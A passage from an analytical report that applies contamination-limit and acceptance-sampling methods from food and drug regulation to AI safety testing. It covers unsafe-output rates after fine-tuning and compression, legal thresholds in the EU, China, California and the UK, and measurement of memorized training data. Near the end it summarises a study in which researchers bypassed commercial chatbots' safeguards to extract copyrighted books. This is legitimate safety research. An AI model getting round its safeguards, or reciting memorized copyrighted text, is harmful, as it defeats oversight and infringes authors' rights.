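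The US uses the same three steps. FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024) recommends testing at least three representative batches. If the amount is no more than 10 percent of the limit and the manufacturer understands and controls the cause, it does not need to add nitrosamines to the product's specification. If the amount is between 10 and 100 percent of the limit, the manufacturer needs to add them. It should not release a batch that is above the limit.

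A drug maker also has to test each lot of an at-risk ingredient until it verifies that the supplier consistently meets the limit. It can then rely on the supplier's certificates, but must periodically check that the supplier's analyses are reliable. If anyone changes the process or an ingredient in a way that could produce nitrosamines, FDA recommends testing again even if earlier results were below 10 percent of the limit. This last rule addresses the mistake of 2011 and is probably the most useful one for AI.

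### Lead in cinnamon applesauce

In 2023, health officials in North Carolina investigated why four children had high levels of lead in their blood. They identified pouches of apple cinnamon puree, sold for infants as young as six months, as the likely source.

FDA's *Investigation of Elevated Lead & Chromium Levels* (2023) reports that the cinnamon sticks came from Sri Lanka and that Ecuadorian authorities found no lead contamination in them. A processor in Ecuador ground the sticks, a distributor called Negasmart sold the powder to the manufacturer Austrofood, and Austrofood's pouches reached American stores through several importers. Ecuadorian authorities consider the processor the likely source of the lead. FDA's leading hypothesis is that somebody added lead chromate, which makes spices heavier and improves their color.

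Two samples of the cinnamon contained 5,110 and 2,270 parts per million of lead. A pouch from a Dollar Tree store contained 2.18 parts per million, more than 200 times the 0.01 that FDA later adopted as its action level for fruit purees. CDC, the US public health agency, counted 566 cases in 44 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico: 130 confirmed, 401 probable and 35 suspect. It did not count children separately, but half of the people in the 90 reports that FDA confirmed were one year old or younger.

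FDA's *Warning Letter AUSTROFOOD S.A.S* (2024) describes how the company's supplier program failed. Austrofood's hazard analysis of September 2023 listed lead in cinnamon as a potential hazard but concluded that it needed no preventive control, because the supplier had no history of problems. The program required a yearly onsite audit of suppliers in Ecuador, but Austrofood did a "desk audit" of Negasmart instead, without visiting. An onsite audit might not have exposed the fraud, since Negasmart bought the powder from someone else. But the cinnamon samples contained 1,000 to 2,300 times as much lead as the Dollar Tree pouch, so even a crude laboratory test would have detected it.

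The importers could also have caught the problem. One of them, Purcell International, had records of onsite audits of Austrofood, but FDA's *Warning Letter Purcell International* (2024) notes that the audits did not address how Austrofood controlled heavy metals. Purcell also had one laboratory result, from June 2023, of less than 0.08 parts per million, which could not show that even the tested lot met a limit of 0.01. A later test of another sample of the applesauce found 1.44 parts per million. At another importer, FDA (2024) found no written hazard analysis for the puree.

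FDA has limited authority over foreign suppliers that don't ship directly to the United States, so it depended on Ecuadorian officials to investigate the firms at the start of the chain, Negasmart and the processor. Documents from the first recall helped more, showing that two supermarket brands contained the same puree. The recall eventually covered about 3 million pouches.

### The same chain for an AI model

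Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its customers. A data supplier collects and cleans text, and a base-model developer trains a general model on it. A fine-tuner trains that model further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations about mortgages. The bank deploys the chatbot with its own instructions and filters. One company may play several of these roles.

| Party | What it can test | Evidence it can pass on | Changes that void the evidence |
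|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Forbidden files, duplicates, a sample of documents for harmful content | Sources, filters used, sample results, a digital fingerprint of the dataset | Adding, relabeling or mixing in data |
| Base-model developer | Unsafe outputs and memorized text in the base model | Test results with the prompts, settings and judge's error rates, and a fingerprint of the weights | Any change to the weights, and often a change in the settings |
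| Fine-tuner | The same things, before and after fine-tuning | Both sets of results, the training data and the settings | More training, merging with another model, compression |
| Deployer | The whole service, including filters, on realistic requests | Failures found in use, reported back to the other three | New instructions, filters or tools, or a new version of the model |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. It shows that the test results belong to this particular model, as a lot number on a certificate of analysis does for a batch, but it doesn't show that the tests were any good. A deployer that uses a model over the internet can't compute the fingerprint, so it needs the developer's promise not to replace the model without notice.

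A data supplier can contribute less to these checks than a food supplier can. A spice merchant can measure the lead in a spice, but a data supplier can't measure the unsafe outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet. It can search its data for harmful text, though the search may miss deliberate poisoning.

### How fine-tuning changes the unsafe-output rate

Fine-tuning is the step that most needs a new test. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless training data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, then sent each version 288 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions.

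Training on general instructions and answers usually weakened the models' refusals, while training on math problems or medical exam questions usually did not. But training on math problems raised one model's rate by 23 to 35 points. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B and finds that one became far less safe and the other only slightly less safe.

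| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Source | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General or programming instructions, training a small add-on | Cao and colleagues | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| The same kinds of data, training all weights | Cao and colleagues | 0.7% | 54–84% |
| Math problems or medical exam questions, training a small add-on | Cao and colleagues | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| UltraMedical version | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | 1.6% | 61.2% |
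| Another medical version | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | 1.6% | 4.8% |

Results are similar for other models and data. In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average harmful rate from 1–5 percent to 19–31 percent, depending on the benchmark.

A fine-tuner that skips the safety test because its data are harmless makes Austrofood's mistake of ruling out a hazard without measuring it. It also cannot rely on a test of an earlier version made from the same data. Cao and colleagues repeated each training run three times, changing only the random starting point, and the results differed by a median of 5 percentage points and a maximum of 26.

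Checking the model's internal activations would not have been enough either. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations at the end of the request. It worked about equally well on all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests, so a fine-tuner who relied on this check alone would have approved every version. The activations still indicated whether a request was harmful, but the model refused less often.

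The fine-tuner should use the same prompts and judge as the base-model developer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a version of Llama that looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing such changes, says the company that did the fine-tuning is best placed to do both. It leaves open whether its repair advice works for a model obtained from someone else without training records, which is a good reason to pass those records on.

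### How compression changes it

Companies often compress a model before they deploy it. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Its effect on safety is usually smaller and harder to predict than that of fine-tuning.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, sent 400 jailbreak prompts to three small models and their compressed copies. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognizing harm. A second model's compliance rate fell by 2.3 points and a third's rose by 3.8, but neither change was statistically significant. Neither the 8-bit copy of Llama nor a 4-bit copy made with different software showed a significant change.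 A buyer therefore can't tell from the number of bits whether a copy is still as safe as the original.

Compression can also make a model less safe. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful medical requests by 17.8 percent. This was the largest drop among the models compared, although the same model kept its accuracy best on one set of medical exam questions. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) finds earlier research on compressing finished models inconclusive, with some studies reporting more resistance to attack and others less. Whoever makes a compressed copy should therefore run the safety test on that copy, even if it answers ordinary questions as well as the original.

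### What suppliers have to disclose

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, license, permitted uses, and the type and origin of its training data.

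The list does not include an unsafe-output rate. A provider could argue that describing the model's limitations is enough, while a customer could reply that it cannot understand those limitations without test results. Free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose a systemic risk, so the law may not require this documentation for many of the models that companies can most easily fine-tune.

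A fine-tuner can become a provider under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 examples per version, which takes far less computing power than that, and still made Llama-3.1-8B comply with about half of all harmful requests. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to whether earlier safety results still apply, even though it is a reasonable measure of how much somebody has built.

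An AI bill of materials could include the missing information. It is a machine-readable list of a system's components, such as its datasets, base model and software, similar to a food company's ingredient records. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. CycloneDX can record a test result with its confidence interval, and both formats can record fingerprints and the model from which another was derived.

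The formats are therefore mature enough, but suppliers can leave the safety fields empty. Documentation is uneven on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) selected popular fine-tuned models from the site for testing, and only some had safety notes. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials for many software products, but the bill has to cover only the top-level components and need not include defect rates.

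### Dividing one limit among four parties

Drug regulators first applied the limits for nitrosamines in valsartan and related drugs to the active ingredient. In November 2020, EMA moved them to the finished medicine, which is what patients swallow. A manufacturer can still use those limits to calculate limits for its ingredients. The daily limit for NDMA is the same in candesartan and valsartan, but EMA's *Sartan medicines* allows ten times the concentration in candesartan because its maximum daily dose is a tenth of valsartan's.

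A limit for an AI service can work the same way. Suppose a standard allows the bank's chatbot to give an unsafe output in response to at most 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. The rate for the whole service is

service rate = (b + f + c) × m

where b is the base model's unsafe-output rate, f is the increase from fine-tuning, c is the increase from compression, and m is the share of unsafe outputs that the bank's filter misses. If the filter misses 5 percent, the model itself may have a rate of 0.0001 / 0.05, or 0.2 percent. The parties could divide this as follows, using the zero-failure rule at 95 percent confidence and assuming that the judge makes no mistakes:

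| Party | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | 1 in 10,000 documents with forbidden content | 29,956 documents, none forbidden |
| Base-model developer | Unsafe-output rate of 0.05% | 5,990 responses, none unsafe |
| Fine-tuner | 0.1 points more, or 0.15% in total | 1,996 responses, none unsafe |
| Deployer, if it compresses the model | 0.05 points more, or 0.2% in total | 1,497 responses, none unsafe |
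| Deployer, for its filter | 5% of unsafe outputs missed | 59 unsafe outputs, all caught |

The data supplier's limit is set on bad documents because nobody knows how to calculate the rate of unsafe outputs from the rate of bad documents. Any effect the bad documents have is already included in the rates that the developer and the fine-tuner measure.

The filter is the weak point. The 59 unsafe outputs should come from the bank's own model, because a filter that recognizes another model's fraudulent emails may miss those from the bank's. But a model with a rate of 0.2 percent has to produce about 29,500 responses to yield 59 unsafe ones. For almost the same effort, the bank could send 29,956 harmful requests to the finished service and check that none gets an unsafe output. The bank should run that test in any case, because it doesn't depend on the formula. The earlier tests are still worth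 running because they take less effort and show who has to fix a problem before the bank builds on a bad model.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 0.7 percent in the test by Cao and colleagues, which is 14 times the base-model developer's share. After fine-tuning on general or programming instructions, 34 to 59 percent of harmful requests succeeded. Even with the bank's filter, the service would exceed its limit by a factor of 170 to 295. A fine-tuner could notice this with far fewer than 1,996 responses, since ten harmful requests would give at least a 98 percent chance of seeing an unsafe output.

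## What AI standards and laws specify today

Most AI laws and standards require developers to keep risks low without giving a number. The main exception is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

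### The numbers in China's standard

A company that offers a chatbot must check a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting data from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect data from that source. It must repeat the check on the data it has collected, and the same limit determines whether it may train on them. The standard sets no sample size for either check, but assessors should look at the records of at least 10 percent of these checks.

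The remaining tests do have sample sizes:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's responses, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's responses, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
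| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Personal information in training data | 4,000 items | None without consent or another legal basis |
| Data whose owners forbade collection | 100 items the company collected itself | None |

Only the 5 percent ceiling for data sources and the 90 percent pass mark for responses appear in the main text. The other thresholds are in an appendix of assessment methods "for reference". The main text is formally voluntary too, since the T in GB/T marks a recommended standard.

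An acceptable item or response contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by name, although some such content would presumably count as endangering national security. Its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), did tell companies to watch for models that could write malware or help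 make biological or chemical weapons.

A democratic country would not want to copy the political part of this list, but it could use the same tests with a different list. The pair of refusal tests is particularly useful because a company can't pass both by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive. The questions that a model must not refuse include ones about China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups.

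The standard does not separate critical defects from minor ones. A company's question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 had 50 questions on terrorism, a model that answered all 50 unacceptably and every other question acceptably would score 97.5 percent on the whole bank, far above the pass mark.

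### What a sample of 4,000 can detect

In the test of training data by people, a dataset passes if at most 160 of 4,000 items are bad. If the items are independent, the binomial distribution gives the following points on the operating characteristic curve:

| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99.98% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

This test is much more discriminating than the one for raw peanuts. It works as well for a trillion items as for a million, as long as the sample is random. But a dataset of a billion documents would almost certainly pass even if 30 million of them were bad.

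The standard sets a pass mark but doesn't state which defect rate the test should reject, or with what confidence. If the limit is 5 percent, as it is for data sources, a dataset exactly at the limit has only a 0.2 percent chance of passing (the consumer's risk). If the limit is 4 percent, a dataset exactly at the limit passes about half the time, and so does one that is very slightly worse.

The test for personal information allows no failures, so a company that passes can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,300 items break the rule. The test for forbidden data is much weaker because it checks only 100 items. A dataset in which 2 percent of the items were forbidden would pass it 13 percent of the time.

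The manual test of the model's responses is less precise than the training data test because it uses only 1,000 questions. A model that fails 8 percent of questions passes the test 99 percent of the time, one that fails 10 percent passes about half the time, and one that fails 12 percent passes 3 percent of the time.

Users would see a failure rate lower than one in ten, because the test uses only questions about the listed risks and applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. If a filter caught 95 percent of the bad responses, about one in 200 of these questions would still get one. That may be tolerable for rude remarks, but it is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 that the earlier example allowed for the bank's chatbot.

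Software has to find 98 percent of the training data acceptable, while people only have to find 96 percent acceptable, possibly because software misses more bad items. If it catches half of them and raises no false alarms, a dataset with 4 percent bad items will appear to have 2 percent. The standard expects companies to use classifiers both to filter training data and to assess what models generate. A company that filters its data with a classifier and then checks them with the same one will find almost nothing wrong, because the classifier will miss the same items again.

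Companies also write their own test questions, and the 2024 document let them carry out the assessment themselves. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. This is sensible during development, but the score will be too high if the final assessment uses the same questions. An outside body could keep the final questions secret, as happens with the AILuminate benchmark.

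### Enforcement in China

The numbers are more binding in practice than the word "recommended" suggests. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the authorities any public chatbot that can influence opinion, and the standard is meant to support that process. Under the 2024 document, companies were to submit their assessment reports with their filings. A pass rate of 85 percent in a report therefore gives an official an easy reason to object.

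There seem to be no public figures on how many services have failed a test, or on whether officials repeat the tests. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The translation's introduction questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The standard calls for a new assessment after each important update, but companies organize it in-house.

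### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk, both from each hazard and in total, "is judged to be acceptable".

The article doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides what qualifies. In most cases the provider decides, because most kinds of high-risk system don't need an outside assessment before going on sale. The provider must also define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand and test the system against them. European law therefore requires a number, but the regulated company chooses it. Under Levy and Perl's certification procedure, a public authority would choose it instead.

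Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which lets buyers compare products.

Harmonized standards are supposed to supply the details. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, and regulators presume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. The standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted a faster procedure to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026.

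The delay also affected the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most such systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Even then, the standards may contain few limits, because the same documents have to cover exam grading, credit scoring and border control. They are more likely to describe how a provider should choose a threshold.

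### "As far as possible" or "reasonable"

The law's drafters disagreed about how much risk a provider must remove. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In 2023, Parliament proposed that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text requires reduction as far as "technically feasible" and says only that the remaining risk must be judged acceptable, without the word "reasonably". But it also limits the whole article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, so both sides can still cite the text in their favor.

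The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued in 2023 that "as far as possible" is unworkable if read narrowly. A developer can always add another filter or test for another month, so the rule sets no stopping point. It also makes no allowance for what users lose. A narrow reading would require the stricter filter from the earlier example, which blocked 40,000 more harmless requests a day to stop 9 more harmful ones, even if those 9 were only for fraudulent emails.

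The case for the stricter wording is that "reasonable" lets a company weigh its own costs against harm to other people. A lender might decide that correcting an error that denies loans to a few hundred qualified applicants a year is too expensive. The applicants, who were not consulted, would probably disagree.

The same dispute arose in European medical device law. The older directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the international standard for risk management allowed them to stop when risks were "as low as reasonably practicable", which many took to mean they could consider cost. In 2012, the European edition of the standard warned that manufacturers could not use cost as a reason to stop reducing risk. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation then defined "as far as possible" to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

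Under that definition, losses to patients count but the manufacturer's spending does not. This would be a good reading for AI too. A developer could refuse to block 40,000 harmless requests a day to stop a few fraudulent emails, but it couldn't use expense as a reason to refuse 1,100 hours of human review. A numerical limit would still be useful, because providers and courts can disagree for years about the balance of benefit and risk.

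### Rules that let developers set their own thresholds

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall under a separate part of the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable ones can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must define their own measurable criteria for acceptable risk and give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that explains how they will apply those criteria. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

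The code also requires "state of the art" methods for modeling risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that the code does not define the term and that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of a meltdown by listing the ways pumps and valves can fail and combining their probabilities, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. This is a good reason for legislators not to write a probability of catastrophe into law. It is a weaker reason for leaving out a failure rate on a specified test, because measuring that rate does not require listing every way the model can fail.

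In the United States, the best-known guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework describes how an organization can identify, measure and manage risks, but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST leaves the tolerance to the organization, its industry and the law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. Large developers of advanced models must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds at which they consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

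A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that there is no shared minimum, so developers face no penalty for falling below one. Under such a law, a developer that promises to block 99.9 percent of jailbreak attempts takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards. Publishing the frameworks may partly offset this disadvantage by letting customers and journalists criticize the vague ones.

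### How developers define the risk they accept

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to score the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm it will accept.

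The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Many also state that the company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, but do not make clear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its safeguards.

The study describes what a complete framework would contain. The company first sets a risk tolerance, then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model can complete a certain simulated cyberattack, its safeguards must block a stated share of misuse attempts. The company must also show why meeting the safeguard requirement keeps the risk within the tolerance. That requirement is, in effect, a limit on a residual defect.

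There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, an organization that promotes better risk management, and took their criteria from a framework that three of them had helped write. They also graded what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what the companies do. A combination of the best practices of all twelve companies would still have scored only 54 percent, so either the whole industry has a long way to go or the criteria are very demanding, and quite possibly both. But the finding on risk tolerance is easy to check by looking for a probability in the frameworks, and a word like "severe" doesn't give one.

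### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in July 2026. They proposed a shared minimum for all companies and a common way to measure it. Companies could still adopt stricter thresholds. Their results differed greatly across the three risks they studied.

The chosen test for cyberattacks is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The first models to complete it were GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and in six of ten in a later evaluation.

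The paper states this rule in terms of a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true success rate. The rule applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero. With the paper's method, a single success is enough to meet this condition, even though the condition is supposed to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the matter. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The strictness of the rule therefore depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a more than 99 percent chance in a hundred. This is not a serious flaw if the standard fixes the number of attempts, which the paper also recommends.

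Anterola and colleagues also estimated the harm by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does. By their central estimate, a company with such a model would have to cut exposure from misuse to about 1.5 percent of what an ordinary public service allows to keep the additional damage below $1 billion a year. This implies that an ordinary public service would add about $67 billion in damage a year. They supplied many of the inputs themselves, call the results illustrative, and acknowledge that the $1 billion figure in SB 53 applies to a single incident, not a year.

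They found that no usable minimum exists yet for biological weapons. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, possibly enhance it, prepare it, spread it and avoid detection. Models already help a lot with the planning, but this matters less if the attacker fails in the laboratory. No single test covers all the steps, can still measure improvement in models and has been validated by several groups.

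The closest substitute is a set of trials in which Anthropic compared people working with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the true factor for Opus 4.5 could easily be above or below 2. Without a sampling plan, comparing the result with the threshold can't show which.

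The third risk is that AI speeds up its own development. The proposed threshold is progress at five times the previous trend for at least three months:

(Cₙ − Cₘ) / (tₙ − tₘ) ≥ 5 × r₀

where Cₙ and Cₘ are the scores of a new model and an earlier one from the same company on an index of many benchmarks, tₙ and tₘ are their release dates, at least three months apart, and r₀ is the earlier trend. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days before. This amounts to 43.6 points a year, against a trend of 16.4, or 2.7 times as fast.

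The number 5 comes from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The two are closer than they sound, because a company that moves at twice the normal speed for a year gains an extra year of progress, and so does one that moves at five times the normal speed for three months. By the same calculation, Mythos Preview represented about seven extra months. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding version because all three companies had already accepted at least that much. This makes agreement easier, but it is like setting a limit for lead at the level of the dirtiest producer.

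All three thresholds would determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. The 1.5 percent figure is more relevant to a limit on residual defects, because it limits how much misuse the safeguards may let through. To check it, an auditor would need to know how often the safeguards fail to stop jailbreaks, how often banned users get new accounts, and how well the company protects the model's weights.

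### Missing thresholds in the United Kingdom

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers and accountability to Parliament.

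Several of the other gaps would make such a threshold hard to apply. Britain has no law on the safety of advanced AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests many of them, but only because developers cooperate, and it has no power to act if it disagrees with a company's own assessment. The committee therefore also lists as a gap the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, verify safety claims independently and stop a release. Without those powers, a developer could refuse to let anyone measure its model's rate of unsafe outputs, even if Parliament set a limit of 1 in 10,000 harmful requests.

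The government has shown some interest. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI on November 30. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted that day.

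## Setting a limit for memorized training data

Memorized text is easier to measure than unsafe outputs or backdoors. A tester who has a model's weights and the original text can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce a passage, without waiting for it to do so. Deciding what counts as reproducing a passage is harder, and the same model can appear to have memorized very little or a great deal depending on the definition.

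### How the definition changes the rate

The usual test is called discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and has it continue with the most likely token at every step. The passage counts as memorized if the model exactly reproduces the other 50 tokens (about 38 words).

This test can miss text that a user would easily get. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. The model ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions but second at the 37th, so in the test it left the original text there and did not return to it. With random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, which many real services use, it had a 16.2 percent chance of reciting the whole passage.

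Hayes and colleagues therefore take the number of attempts into account. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts with the same prompt have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. If q is the probability per attempt, this means

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

Solving for n gives the same formula as the zero-failure rule, but here n is the number of attempts someone needs to extract a passage with probability p. For the Pythia passage, q is 0.162, so six attempts give a 65 percent chance of success, ten give 83 percent and 17 give 95 percent. At p = 0.95, the passage is therefore extractable with n = 17 but not with n = 10.

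Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for n and p, because the right values depend on what information was memorized. A model can recite a stock phrase on the first try without harm. Leaking a credit card number is a problem even if it takes many attempts, because a thief can check elsewhere which of the generated numbers is real.

Three other choices also affect the rate:

- Length of the passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90 percent, a passage of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5 percent and one of 100 tokens less than 0.003 percent.

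- Length of the prompt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 percent with prompts of 800.

- Exact or near match. In its 2025 report on the Gemma 3 models, Google also counted passages that differed from the original by up to 10 percent. This raised the rate by a factor of about 24 on average.

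### Low averages and whole books

Some developers publish memorization rates for their own models. In its 2024 report on Gemma 2, Google gave a rate below 0.1 percent, based on running the test with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations on samples of the training data. For Gemma 3, Google reported a lower rate and found no personal information in the memorized text. These figures are useful for comparing one generation of models with the next, but they are averages over a very large and mixed collection of text.

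The study of books instead looked at single works, testing 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Every ten characters in each book, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would continue a 50-token prompt with the exact next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 percent.

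The researchers ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained, to check that high probabilities were not lucky guesses. In one such novel, no passage had a probability above 1 in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and popular quotes.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books consists of passages that a model reproduces with at least the given probability per attempt.

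| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta over its use of Books3, yet the model had memorized almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Popular books are memorized most, probably because so many copies and quotations of them are online. The researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand, including many popular ones, so the results do not give a memorization rate for books in general.

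Google reported a memorization rate below 0.1 percent for the model family that includes Gemma 2 27B. That model was also among the seven largest in the study, all of which had memorized large parts of some popular books. The two findings are compatible because memorizing a few whole books hardly affects an average over trillions of tokens.

Developers evidently have some control over memorization. About 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4 to 6 percent from two models of similar size by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Part of the gap may be because those companies trained on fewer copies of the book, or only on excerpts, but developers also control what data they train on.

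### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial services add refusals and filters, which should make extraction harder. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these services in August and September 2025 with 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two models complied directly, while the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two.

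They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best runs recovered the following shares:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
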